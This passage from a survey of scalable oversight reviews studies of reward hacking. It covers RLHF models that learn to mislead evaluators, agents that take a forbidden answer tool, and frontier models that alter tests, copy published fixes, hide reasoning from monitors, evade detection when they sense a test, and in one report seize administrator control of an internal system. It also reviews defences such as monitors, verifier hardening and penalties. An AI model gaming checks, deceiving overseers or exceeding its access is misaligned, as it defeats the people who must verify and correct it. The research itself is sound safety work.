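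The paper tested an algorithm that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs on four versions of these examples. The algorithm found the truly best policy in three versions, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In one of those three, the theory still predicted ambiguity, and the paper attributes that success to luck. In the fourth version, the agent still hid errors.

### Access and skill

In the example with policies A and B, a more capable evaluator would do no better on any single report, because a clean report from A is identical to one from B. Greater ability would help only if the evaluator used it to get more information, for instance by running the software or keeping a record of each policy's past work.

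*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes evaluators who cannot see everything an agent did from evaluators who cannot judge what they see. For example, an evaluator may have a complete attempt at a mathematical proof but be unable to tell whether it is correct. In the paper's theory, both problems make the evaluator's beliefs about a trajectory differ from what it contains. More evidence helps with the first problem, and more skill helps with the second. Most weak-to-strong experiments vary only the evaluator's skill.

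### People who approved more wrong answers

The best-known experiment with human evaluators is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot replies and a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model got a reward if its program passed a problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

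People then judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the output came from before or after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per passage question and could read the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
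|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column gives the evaluators' false-positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which measures how convincing the wrong answers were. After RLHF, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments more consistent. The programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed four evaluator-written tests but only 27% of the full set. In control runs that used the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose, and the false-positive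 rate rose much less than in the main runs.

These evaluators had the passage in front of them and were limited more by time than by access. The reward models had less to work with. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined Wen and colleagues' code and found that both question-answering reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage. The code also cut the policy's passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, and it cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that these limits were deliberate, to imitate supervisors who cannot check everything, but the original paper does not mention them.

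Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control run contradicts this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore account for part of the difference. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the programming result still stands, but its size is less certain.

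Lang and colleagues' model assumes that the agent knows what the evaluator cannot see. The question-answering result fits this model poorly because the policy had not read the passage, so it could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by arguing better. The programming result fits more closely. The reward depended on two of 34 tests, and the policy learned to write programs that passed a few simple tests without solving the problem.

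### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

In one task from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language model agents answered questions by searching for information, but they also had a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the final answer regardless of how the agent found it. Before training, three agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After training they used it on 99.7% to 100%, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from between 16% and 33% to zero.

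The agents mostly did not disguise their use of the forbidden tool, and presented its answers as ordinary search results on only 5% to 15% of questions. The evaluation did not cover tool calls, so hiding them gained the agents nothing.

The paper reports that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks, but its results table supports this only for the search task. In a role-playing task, where agents could hide their mistakes or bad motives from a user, deception rose from 88% to 93% for one agent and fell for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%. In a simulated online shop, agents used forbidden tools less often after training, though still about once per task. The team built the shortcuts into the tasks, so the results show how fully training exploits a shortcut the supervisor does not see, but not how often real tasks contain one.

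### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

One proposed remedy is to work out what the evaluator believed had happened and treat the feedback as a judgment of that. In an early RLHF experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could learn that people want the ball grasped, and stop rewarding the hand for being in front of it.

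Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic for people to hold probabilities over whole trajectories, as in the 2024 model. In theirs, the evaluator thinks in features, such as whether the software works, and each feature has a value. Take the clean log again, with one feature for a working installation and one for hidden errors. The evaluator is sure of the first and gives the second a 50% chance, so the rating of 3 means

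value of installation + 0.5 × value of hiding = 3

This equation has many solutions. Now suppose the evaluator also rates a full log, in which the software works but the agent plainly switched off the error messages, and gives it 1:

value of installation + value of hiding = 1

Solving the two equations gives 5 for the installation and −4 for hiding. The algorithm can then score every trajectory with hidden errors at 1, even where the evaluator saw a clean log and rated it 3. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if weighted combinations of the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations can reproduce the true features of every possible trajectory. The evaluator therefore needs to see enough different cases, but not everything each time.

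The evaluator's beliefs are hard to know, and they differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but only where there is no ambiguity to begin with. Lang and Forré relax the requirement further by letting the algorithm use its own features, provided that a linear formula translates them into the evaluator's in a way that matches the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest adapting a large language model's internal features for this purpose, but they have not tested the idea. This approach also requires a model that predicts what people will believe, the ability that makes the human simulator of *Eliciting latent knowledge* possible. An agent with access to such predictions could use them to choose which failures to hide.

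### Waiting for the outcome

Developers could also ask for feedback only after the results are known, for example once a user has worked with the installed software for a week. Users would then notice some of policy B's hidden failures. If they notice a share x of them, B scores 1 − 0.5x, so A, at 0.60, scores higher only when x is above 80%. If they notice 70%, B still scores 0.65.

Waiting also slows training, and some harms take years to appear or can never be traced to the agent. Training would still reward failures that stay hidden during the wait, so a policy that can fail in several ways would shift towards those that take longest to appear.

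### Giving the supervisor fuller logs

The most direct remedy is to let the evaluator see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on partial observations with a few high-effort ones based on everything. Suppose the evaluator reads the complete log for one task in ten and deducts a penalty for each hidden failure it finds. B hides a failure in half its tasks, so the evaluator catches a hidden failure in 5% of B's tasks, and a penalty of more than 8 points brings B's score below A's. Li and colleagues give a stricter general condition: the expected penalty must exceed what the policy gains from the evaluator's mistakes. B gains an average of 0.5 points per task that way, so the penalty would have to be more than 10 points.

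A supervisor with full logs may still be unable to evaluate them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. An agent's log may run to thousands of lines, and a supervisor who has to condense it loses access to some of the details again. *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long projects between a working agent and a supervising one, gives the supervisor the most recent exchanges word for word but only summaries of earlier ones, so the supervisor could miss a false claim that depends on a detail from early in the project.

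Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that access to an agent's complete trajectory is not enough by itself. They gave the trajectory to a monitor model and asked it to name any deceptive behaviour, quote the evidence and explain the link between them. A fixed verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, checked each accusation, and the agent lost reward for each accusation the verifier upheld. These runs began with agents that had already learned the shortcut. The table gives the share of search questions on which the agent used the forbidden tool.

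| Agent | After training on final answers | Monitor not trained | Monitor trained alongside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

The untrained monitor could see every tool call, but the agents still used the shortcut widely. Training the monitor with the verifier's verdict as its reward eliminated the shortcut, and the agents then answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly.

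The result also held when the monitor was weaker than the agent. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model monitored the Qwen3-8B agent, forbidden use again fell to zero, and the agent answered 47.8% of questions correctly, compared with 47.4% under the stronger monitor. The weaker monitor caught fewer violations early in training and usually needed more updates.

That is good evidence that a weak supervisor with full access can control a stronger agent, but not all of the supervision was weak, because the verifier that settled every accusation was a Qwen3-8B model, the same as the agent. Calls to forbidden tools are also easy to prove, since the monitor only has to quote them from the log. The role-playing task is closer to the harder case, in which the log records what the agent told the user but nothing in it is forbidden outright. On that task, the weak monitor reduced the Qwen3-8B agent's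 deception rate from 30.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning to 5.6%, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol.

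## Reward hacking in the training of frontier reasoning and coding models

Li and colleagues deliberately built a forbidden shortcut into their tasks. The test suites and scoring programs used to train frontier models have unintentional flaws, which a capable policy can find. Companies publish little about how often models exploit these flaws during training. Most public evidence comes from evaluations of finished models, where a high score earns the model no reward. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, treats cheating in evaluations as a sign of what the models learned in training, since the tasks are probably similar. METR also notes that a model may instead read a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

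### Reports from training

The best-known evidence from training itself comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., March 2025), which reported that a weaker model could flag reward hacking by reading a stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints excerpts from these chains of thought, in which OpenAI models decide during training to make a check always succeed or to skip work that the tests don't examine.

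This result is favourable for weak supervision. The weaker model didn't have to solve the programming problem, because the stronger one had written down what it was doing. But this advantage may be lost in training. According to Rogero, using such a monitor in the training signal can lead models to obscure their reasoning while they continue to hack.

Suppose 10% of the solutions that pass the tests are cheats, and a monitor catches 60% of them. If the developer gives those no reward, cheats fall from 10% to about 4% of rewarded solutions. The remaining cheats are all of a kind the monitor misses, and they are the only cheats that further training reinforces. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift in their small policy, which moved to another pattern after they blocked the first. METR (2026) listed not training against the chain of thought among OpenAI's good safety practices.

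Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research of what the reasoning model o3 does when human instructions conflict with the grader. o3 strongly tended to follow the grader, and this tendency grew during training. In another case, Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub operations, and its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic examined what else models learn when they learn to hack rewards in production reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, these models also deceived, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research much more often. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better, though Rogero notes that it has gaps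 and that researchers poorly understand why it works. If the finding holds generally, a verifier's mistake can do harm beyond wrong answers on the task where it occurs.

The verifier does not check everything models do during training. Rogero writes that for over two months in 2026, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI agents also attacked the model repository Hugging Face that month, but during an evaluation, not training. OpenAI and METR examined that attack in reports in August.

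### Cheating in METR's evaluations

METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks before its release in 2025. On HCAST, which consists largely of software tasks, it found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 hacked in every run. The model typically altered the tests or scoring code, or found the answer the scorer checked against. METR suggests that RE-Bench made hacking easier by showing the model the entire scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the model acted through different software.

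The true rates may be higher, because the two methods METR used to pick out runs for people to review can miss cases. One looked for unusually high scores, and the other had a language model read the transcripts. On a set of runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two cases, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

o3 often recognised its own behaviour as cheating. Asked whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task METR ran the model 20 times with each of five prompts, and o3 planned to hack in 16 of the runs with the original prompt. An instruction to use only methods the designer likely intended gave 19, "Please do not cheat" gave 16, and "Please do not reward hack" gave 14. With 20 runs each, most of these differences could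 be chance.

METR could not reliably estimate the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on test tasks. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

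METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and cautions that prompts and task wording can affect such rates. The model's proxy score differed so much from its true ability that the estimate depended mainly on how the evaluators treated cheating.

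### Tests that only a cheat can pass

METR had to decide case by case what counted as cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by altering one expected result or by adding a check that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone.

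GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result, in which an agent works on a real repository with many files. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with the same change, which are self-contained programming problems. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting checks. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so lack of ability does not seem to have been the main cause.

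Prompt wording strongly affected cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting checks. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, which gave it a legitimate way to finish. METR's prompts only prohibited cheating, which may be why they had so little effect. Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let models abandon a SWE-bench task and ask for human help. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

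The team also had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the transcripts of successful cheats. On LiveCodeBench, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of them. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent wrote code that matched the faulty test and contradicted its instructions, and justified the code as backward compatibility. A monitor that reads only the agent's messages and code can miss a cheat when the agent's justification sounds like ordinary engineering.

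### Whether supervision is falling behind

These findings are often taken as evidence that supervision is falling behind capability. A verifier improves only when someone notices and fixes a flaw, while each generation of models gets better at finding ways to score highly, and training reinforces the ways that work. By this argument, newer models should hack more often, and graders should miss more of the hacking. Rogero cites a version of this argument from the Qwen team, in which reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents become too capable for the verifiers that check their work.

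Reward hacking has persisted even though developers have an incentive to remove it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five used shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model it tested still tried to hack an environment hardened against reward hacking. Some models continued even after recognising that they were in a benchmark.

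The low catch rates on SWE-bench also support the argument, and they are directly relevant to weak supervision because the monitors had the transcripts and still misjudged them. Detection was poorer on complex tasks, but Zhong and colleagues' overall figures don't show whether it was also poorer for more capable agents. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, found a language model judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous cases of reward hacking.

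Much of the other evidence concerns environments that leak solutions, where a judge's ability hardly matters. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it found the fix in the repository's stored history. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found agents looking up published solutions to its cybersecurity challenges. These lookups are visible in the log, so a fairly weak supervisor with access to it could catch them.

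Jain's figures also suggest that Opus 4.8 often didn't need to look up the fix. Retrieved fixes made up 63% of its successful solutions, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. With the history removed and the internet restricted, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. If the audited attempts were typical, the model could solve on its own roughly three-quarters of the problems whose fixes it had retrieved.

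Leaky environments still fit a broader version of the argument. The same restrictions lowered the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, so a leak that had barely mattered for one model added 14 points to another's score within two generations. The benchmark's designers had not foreseen that. Closing the leak directly fixes this failure to anticipate what an agent might do, but it wouldn't stop a model from fooling a judge that can't recognise a wrong answer.

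Discussions of reward hacking often pool rates from tests that measure different things. The 0.7% for o3 on HCAST comes from ordinary tasks, while GPT-5's 76% comes from tasks it could pass only by cheating. Rates also vary between tests of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported in October 2026. It scored 4.1% on a test by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. It cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark described by peralice (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

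Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. A developer would deal with such careless or harmful work differently from a model that rewrites its own tests.

### Comparing generations of models

If the argument is right, hacking will rise from one model generation to the next when the verifier stays the same. To test this, evaluators would give successive models the same tasks, prompts, tools and number of attempts. They would count both failed and successful attempts to cheat, and reviewers with more information than the verifier would decide which runs were honest. Several published comparisons meet some of these conditions.

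| Source and measure | Developer | Older to newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: passed tasks with a confirmed hack, SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic | Opus 4.7, 24%; Fable 5, 73%; Fable 5.1, 11% |
| Luo and colleagues: same measure | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 2%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 68%; GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Jain: points lost in a sealed environment, SWE-bench Multilingual | Anthropic | Opus 4.6, 0.3; Opus 4.7, 4.3; Opus 4.8, 9.1 |
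| Jain: same measure | OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 3.8; GPT-5.5, 3.4 |
| *Reward Hacking*: impossible coding problems | Anthropic | Opus 4.6, 45.0%; Mythos Preview, 37.5% |

The largest study, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026), comes from the data company Scale AI. Language model judges reviewed 3,810 attempts that had passed their benchmarks. They recorded a hack only if the transcript showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the bypass affected its grade or was meant to. Two human reviewers also checked a sample of 39 attempts. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges agreed with them on all 31.

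Cheating rates rose steeply, then fell sharply with the latest models. Part of the fall arises because Luo and colleagues counted only tasks the models had passed, so a task drops out of the count if a model stops cheating on it and then fails. To check this for Anthropic's models, they compared Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the 36 tasks both had passed. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of them and Fable 5.1 on four, so most of the drop remains.

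Luo and colleagues call their comparison descriptive because they did not give every model the same access to the network or to the repository's history. Access to the history matters especially because stored fixes were the most important route to a hack. A hack rate of 0% could therefore come from a sealed environment or from a model less prone to hacking. A task also counts as hacked if any passing attempt on it was hacked. A model that hacks in 20% of its passing attempts would have a hack rate of 20% with one passing attempt per task and 49% with three, if the passing attempts were independent.

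Jain's comparison controls the conditions better, because every model ran in the same two environments. The loss grew with each new Claude model but not between the two GPT models. This loss is an indirect measure of hacking, since a model that looks up a fix it could have written loses nothing when the fix is gone. Jain also notes that instructions to work without stopping led to more hacking attempts.

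*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview hacked less often than Opus 4.6 on impossible coding problems when both were instructed not to, at rates of 20.0% and 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, a similar instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

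In these comparisons, reward hacking rates differ at least as much between developers as between model generations, and they don't rise steadily with capability. Fakti.bg reports that in Gray Swan's results from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. How a developer trains its models seems to matter a great deal.

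Low rates could also mean that models recognise the tests. peralice added one line to the prompt of a task built to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On most of the wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated. Where the grader did flag cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader, then found that the model had misstated the numbers its code used. peralice calls the results, which came from a few days' work, tentative, but they illustrate a concern that METR had raised in June, that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to evade detection.

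As of December 2026, no published study appears to meet all the conditions for a fixed-verifier comparison. Such a comparison would measure finished models, so it would not show whether stronger policies exploit an unchanged verifier more during training. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to testing this in their runs with policies of three sizes, but those policies answered medical questions and had no tests to alter or repository to search.

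## Methods that make a weak check harder to exploit

Developers can repair a weak verifier so that wrong answers no longer score well. They can limit how far the policy moves towards high scores, for instance by using a small β in the tilting formula. They can also change what the score covers, so that a strategy spread over several steps earns no extra reward.

### How many checks a model can defeat

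Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first measured how many existing checks could be exploited. They took 1,860 tasks in which an agent types commands into a terminal and a program checks the result. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each check without doing the task, and did not show them the checking program.

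The attempts passed 4,848 times, and a language model judged 75% of those passes to be cheats. The cheats occurred in 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. The team reviewed the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had at least one confirmed cheat. The models were told to cheat, so these figures measure how many checks are weak, not how often a model would exploit them unprompted.

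### A weaker model that attacks and repairs

The main experiment tested whether a weaker model could repair such checks well enough to stop stronger models from exploiting them. GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs, and the attackers in the final test included the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method starts by moving the verifier into a sandbox that the agent cannot modify. Only a specified list of output files passes from the agent's workspace to the sandbox. A loop then runs for up to 15 rounds:

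1. An attacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without completing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a judge decides whether it cheated or solved the task legitimately.
3. A fixer studies the cheat and proposes a patch to the verifier, the workspace or the list of files.
4. The patch goes through three validation gates. If it fails one, the fixer gets the reason and tries again.
5. An accepted patch becomes the target of the next attack.

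The gates are needed because the easiest way to stop cheating is to reject almost every solution. Patch review turns down patches that weaken real checks or change what the task requires. Replay checks that every stored legitimate solution still passes. In the fresh solve, a solver that sees only the original instructions has to complete the task again. In one case, a patch passed all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. The fresh solve caught this, and the fixer restored the file.

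Zeng and colleagues tested the result on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task. The table gives success rates per attempt. Where it gives three figures, they are for the original task, the task after separation, and the task after the full loop.

| Model | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, with the verifier's code | Legitimate solving, original → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
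| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Separation alone accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in unhinted cheating for Sol and Opus 5, and about a fifth for Gemini. It did little against attackers who could read the verifier's code, where most of the progress came from the loop.

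Attacking and repairing the verifier in a loop made it harder to exploit than repairing it once. When the team collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair, with the same gates, Opus 5 with access to the code still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the loop.

Luna's main advantage was access to the verifier's code. When the attacker in the loop could not read that code, Opus 5 with access to it had a final success rate of 91.2%. Removing the gates lowered that rate further, to 57.5%, but also lowered the legitimate solve rate from 91.2% to 71.2%. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some of the judging and review.

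### What the repaired checks still allow

Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 73 of the 102 tasks when it had the code, and on 18 when it had no hints. A model can attempt a task far more than three times during reinforcement learning, so these counts are a better guide to the risk in training than the per-attempt rates.

The drop in legitimate solve rates was also larger, at four to eight points, on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Opus 5 still cheated in 35.1% of unhinted attempts on these tasks.

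GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the attackers, and it also judged whether each attacker's successes, including its own, were cheats. If it mistook subtle cheats for honest work, the final cheating rates are too low, and subtle cheats are probably the ones that survive repair. The solve rates may be too high, because they count every attempt that earned the reward, with no check for cheating.

The fresh solve may also limit how far the method extends. The gate accepts a patch only if the solver, apparently Luna, completes the task, so it would reject every patch, good or bad, on tasks too hard for the weaker model. Zeng and colleagues selected tasks that Luna could complete when given a reference solution. They did not train any policy against the repaired checks.

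### Repair by auditing some of the answers

A developer who cannot fix the verifier can instead check some of the answers it accepts. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can neither reveal wrong answers the verifier accepted nor support a reliable correction. Correction is unreliable because a rule that makes errors rarer in one case would make correct answers rarer in another case with the same record.

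One remedy audits accepted answers to find out which are correct. It then applies a correction that lowers the probability of the errors found, after removing any part of the correction that would change how fast total acceptance grows. The theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, along with some errors. If total acceptance grows at the same rate while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

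In the team's digit-replacement task, ordinary training ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The task probably made partial auditing look easy, because most errors came from copying the same kind of hint. More varied errors would need more audits. The audits were also always right, whereas a weak supervisor would make mistakes.

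### Penalties that hold the policy back

The KL penalty is the standard limit on optimisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and OLMo left it out for rewards based on fixed rules because it slows training and may not improve results.

Their alternative rests on a guess about the shape of a verifier's errors. If a judge overrates only a narrow set of answers, such as those with odd formatting, a small change to the policy changes its score sharply. Training can avoid such places by maximising

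average score − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how steeply the score changes as the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then prefers broad regions where many similar answers score well.

Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K with either a program that checked the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge was given the correct answer, so its task was easier than a weak supervisor's would be. The table gives test accuracy.

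| Training | 0.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty kept the 1.5B policy from collapsing, but it lowered the 0.5B policy's score by eight points when the reward was reliable. The gradient penalty did better in every column. The runs trained against the judge without a penalty also conflict with the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference, since the larger policy ended far below its starting point while the smaller one improved. The 1.5B figures seem to come from one run each, so this is weak evidence.

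Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favour a wrong answer if the judge overrates a broad region around it. The fluent but mistaken solutions that fooled Wang's judges may form such a region, because a solution can go wrong in many ordinary ways and still look right. The theory behind the penalty also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete words.

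A related method, reference resets, periodically makes the current policy the new anchor for the KL penalty. Under the tilting formula, several resets are equivalent to one run with a proportionally weaker penalty. But for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, no single penalty strength matched the results with resets. The model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, was 62.2% with a fixed anchor and 78.1% with resets. The outcome can therefore depend on how the optimisation is carried out as well as on its total amount.

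### Taking the most cautious of several scores

Another way to restrain a policy is to score its answers with several reward models and trust their scores less when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two versions. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score.

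Suppose three reward models score a wrong answer 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and a correct one 0.7 each. The wrong answer has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.70, but the correct one has the higher minimum, 0.7 against 0.2. In the 2023 experiments, both versions always reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

The protection an ensemble gives depends on its models making different mistakes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by giving one language model several output layers, each producing a score. It also cites earlier work in which ensembles were more effective when their members had been pretrained separately, from different random starting points. Reward models that all learn from the same weak supervisor's labels would probably share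 its systematic errors, so even the lowest of their scores could be too high. Shared biases limit other combinations of weak verifiers in the same way.

### Why stopping early needs the true reward

If true quality rises and then falls, a developer can find the peak and stop there only by measuring the true reward. Kenton and colleagues needed an answer key to find the peak, and Mahmoud and colleagues relied on an outside benchmark.

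Moya and colleagues proved that a stopping rule that uses only the training record would stop at the same step whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The strength of a penalty is equally hard to choose. Ackermann and colleagues chose theirs by grid search, and in their chat experiments they stopped training according to a win rate that appears to come from GPT-4.1 nano, which also judged the final results.

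A few hundred trusted labels per checkpoint can still reveal a collapse in accuracy, but they cannot show exactly which checkpoint was most accurate. If accuracy is around 70% and the developer labels a fresh sample of answers at each checkpoint, distinguishing a ten-point fall from random variation takes about 170 labels per sample, while a three-point fall takes about 1,900. On tasks that nobody can grade reliably, the developer would not have even a few hundred trusted labels.

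### Rewarding each step by its foreseeable value

*MONA*, or myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses exploits that an overseer may never notice. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through two or more steps, none of which would have been enough on its own.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with

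reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

whereas MONA credits it with

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

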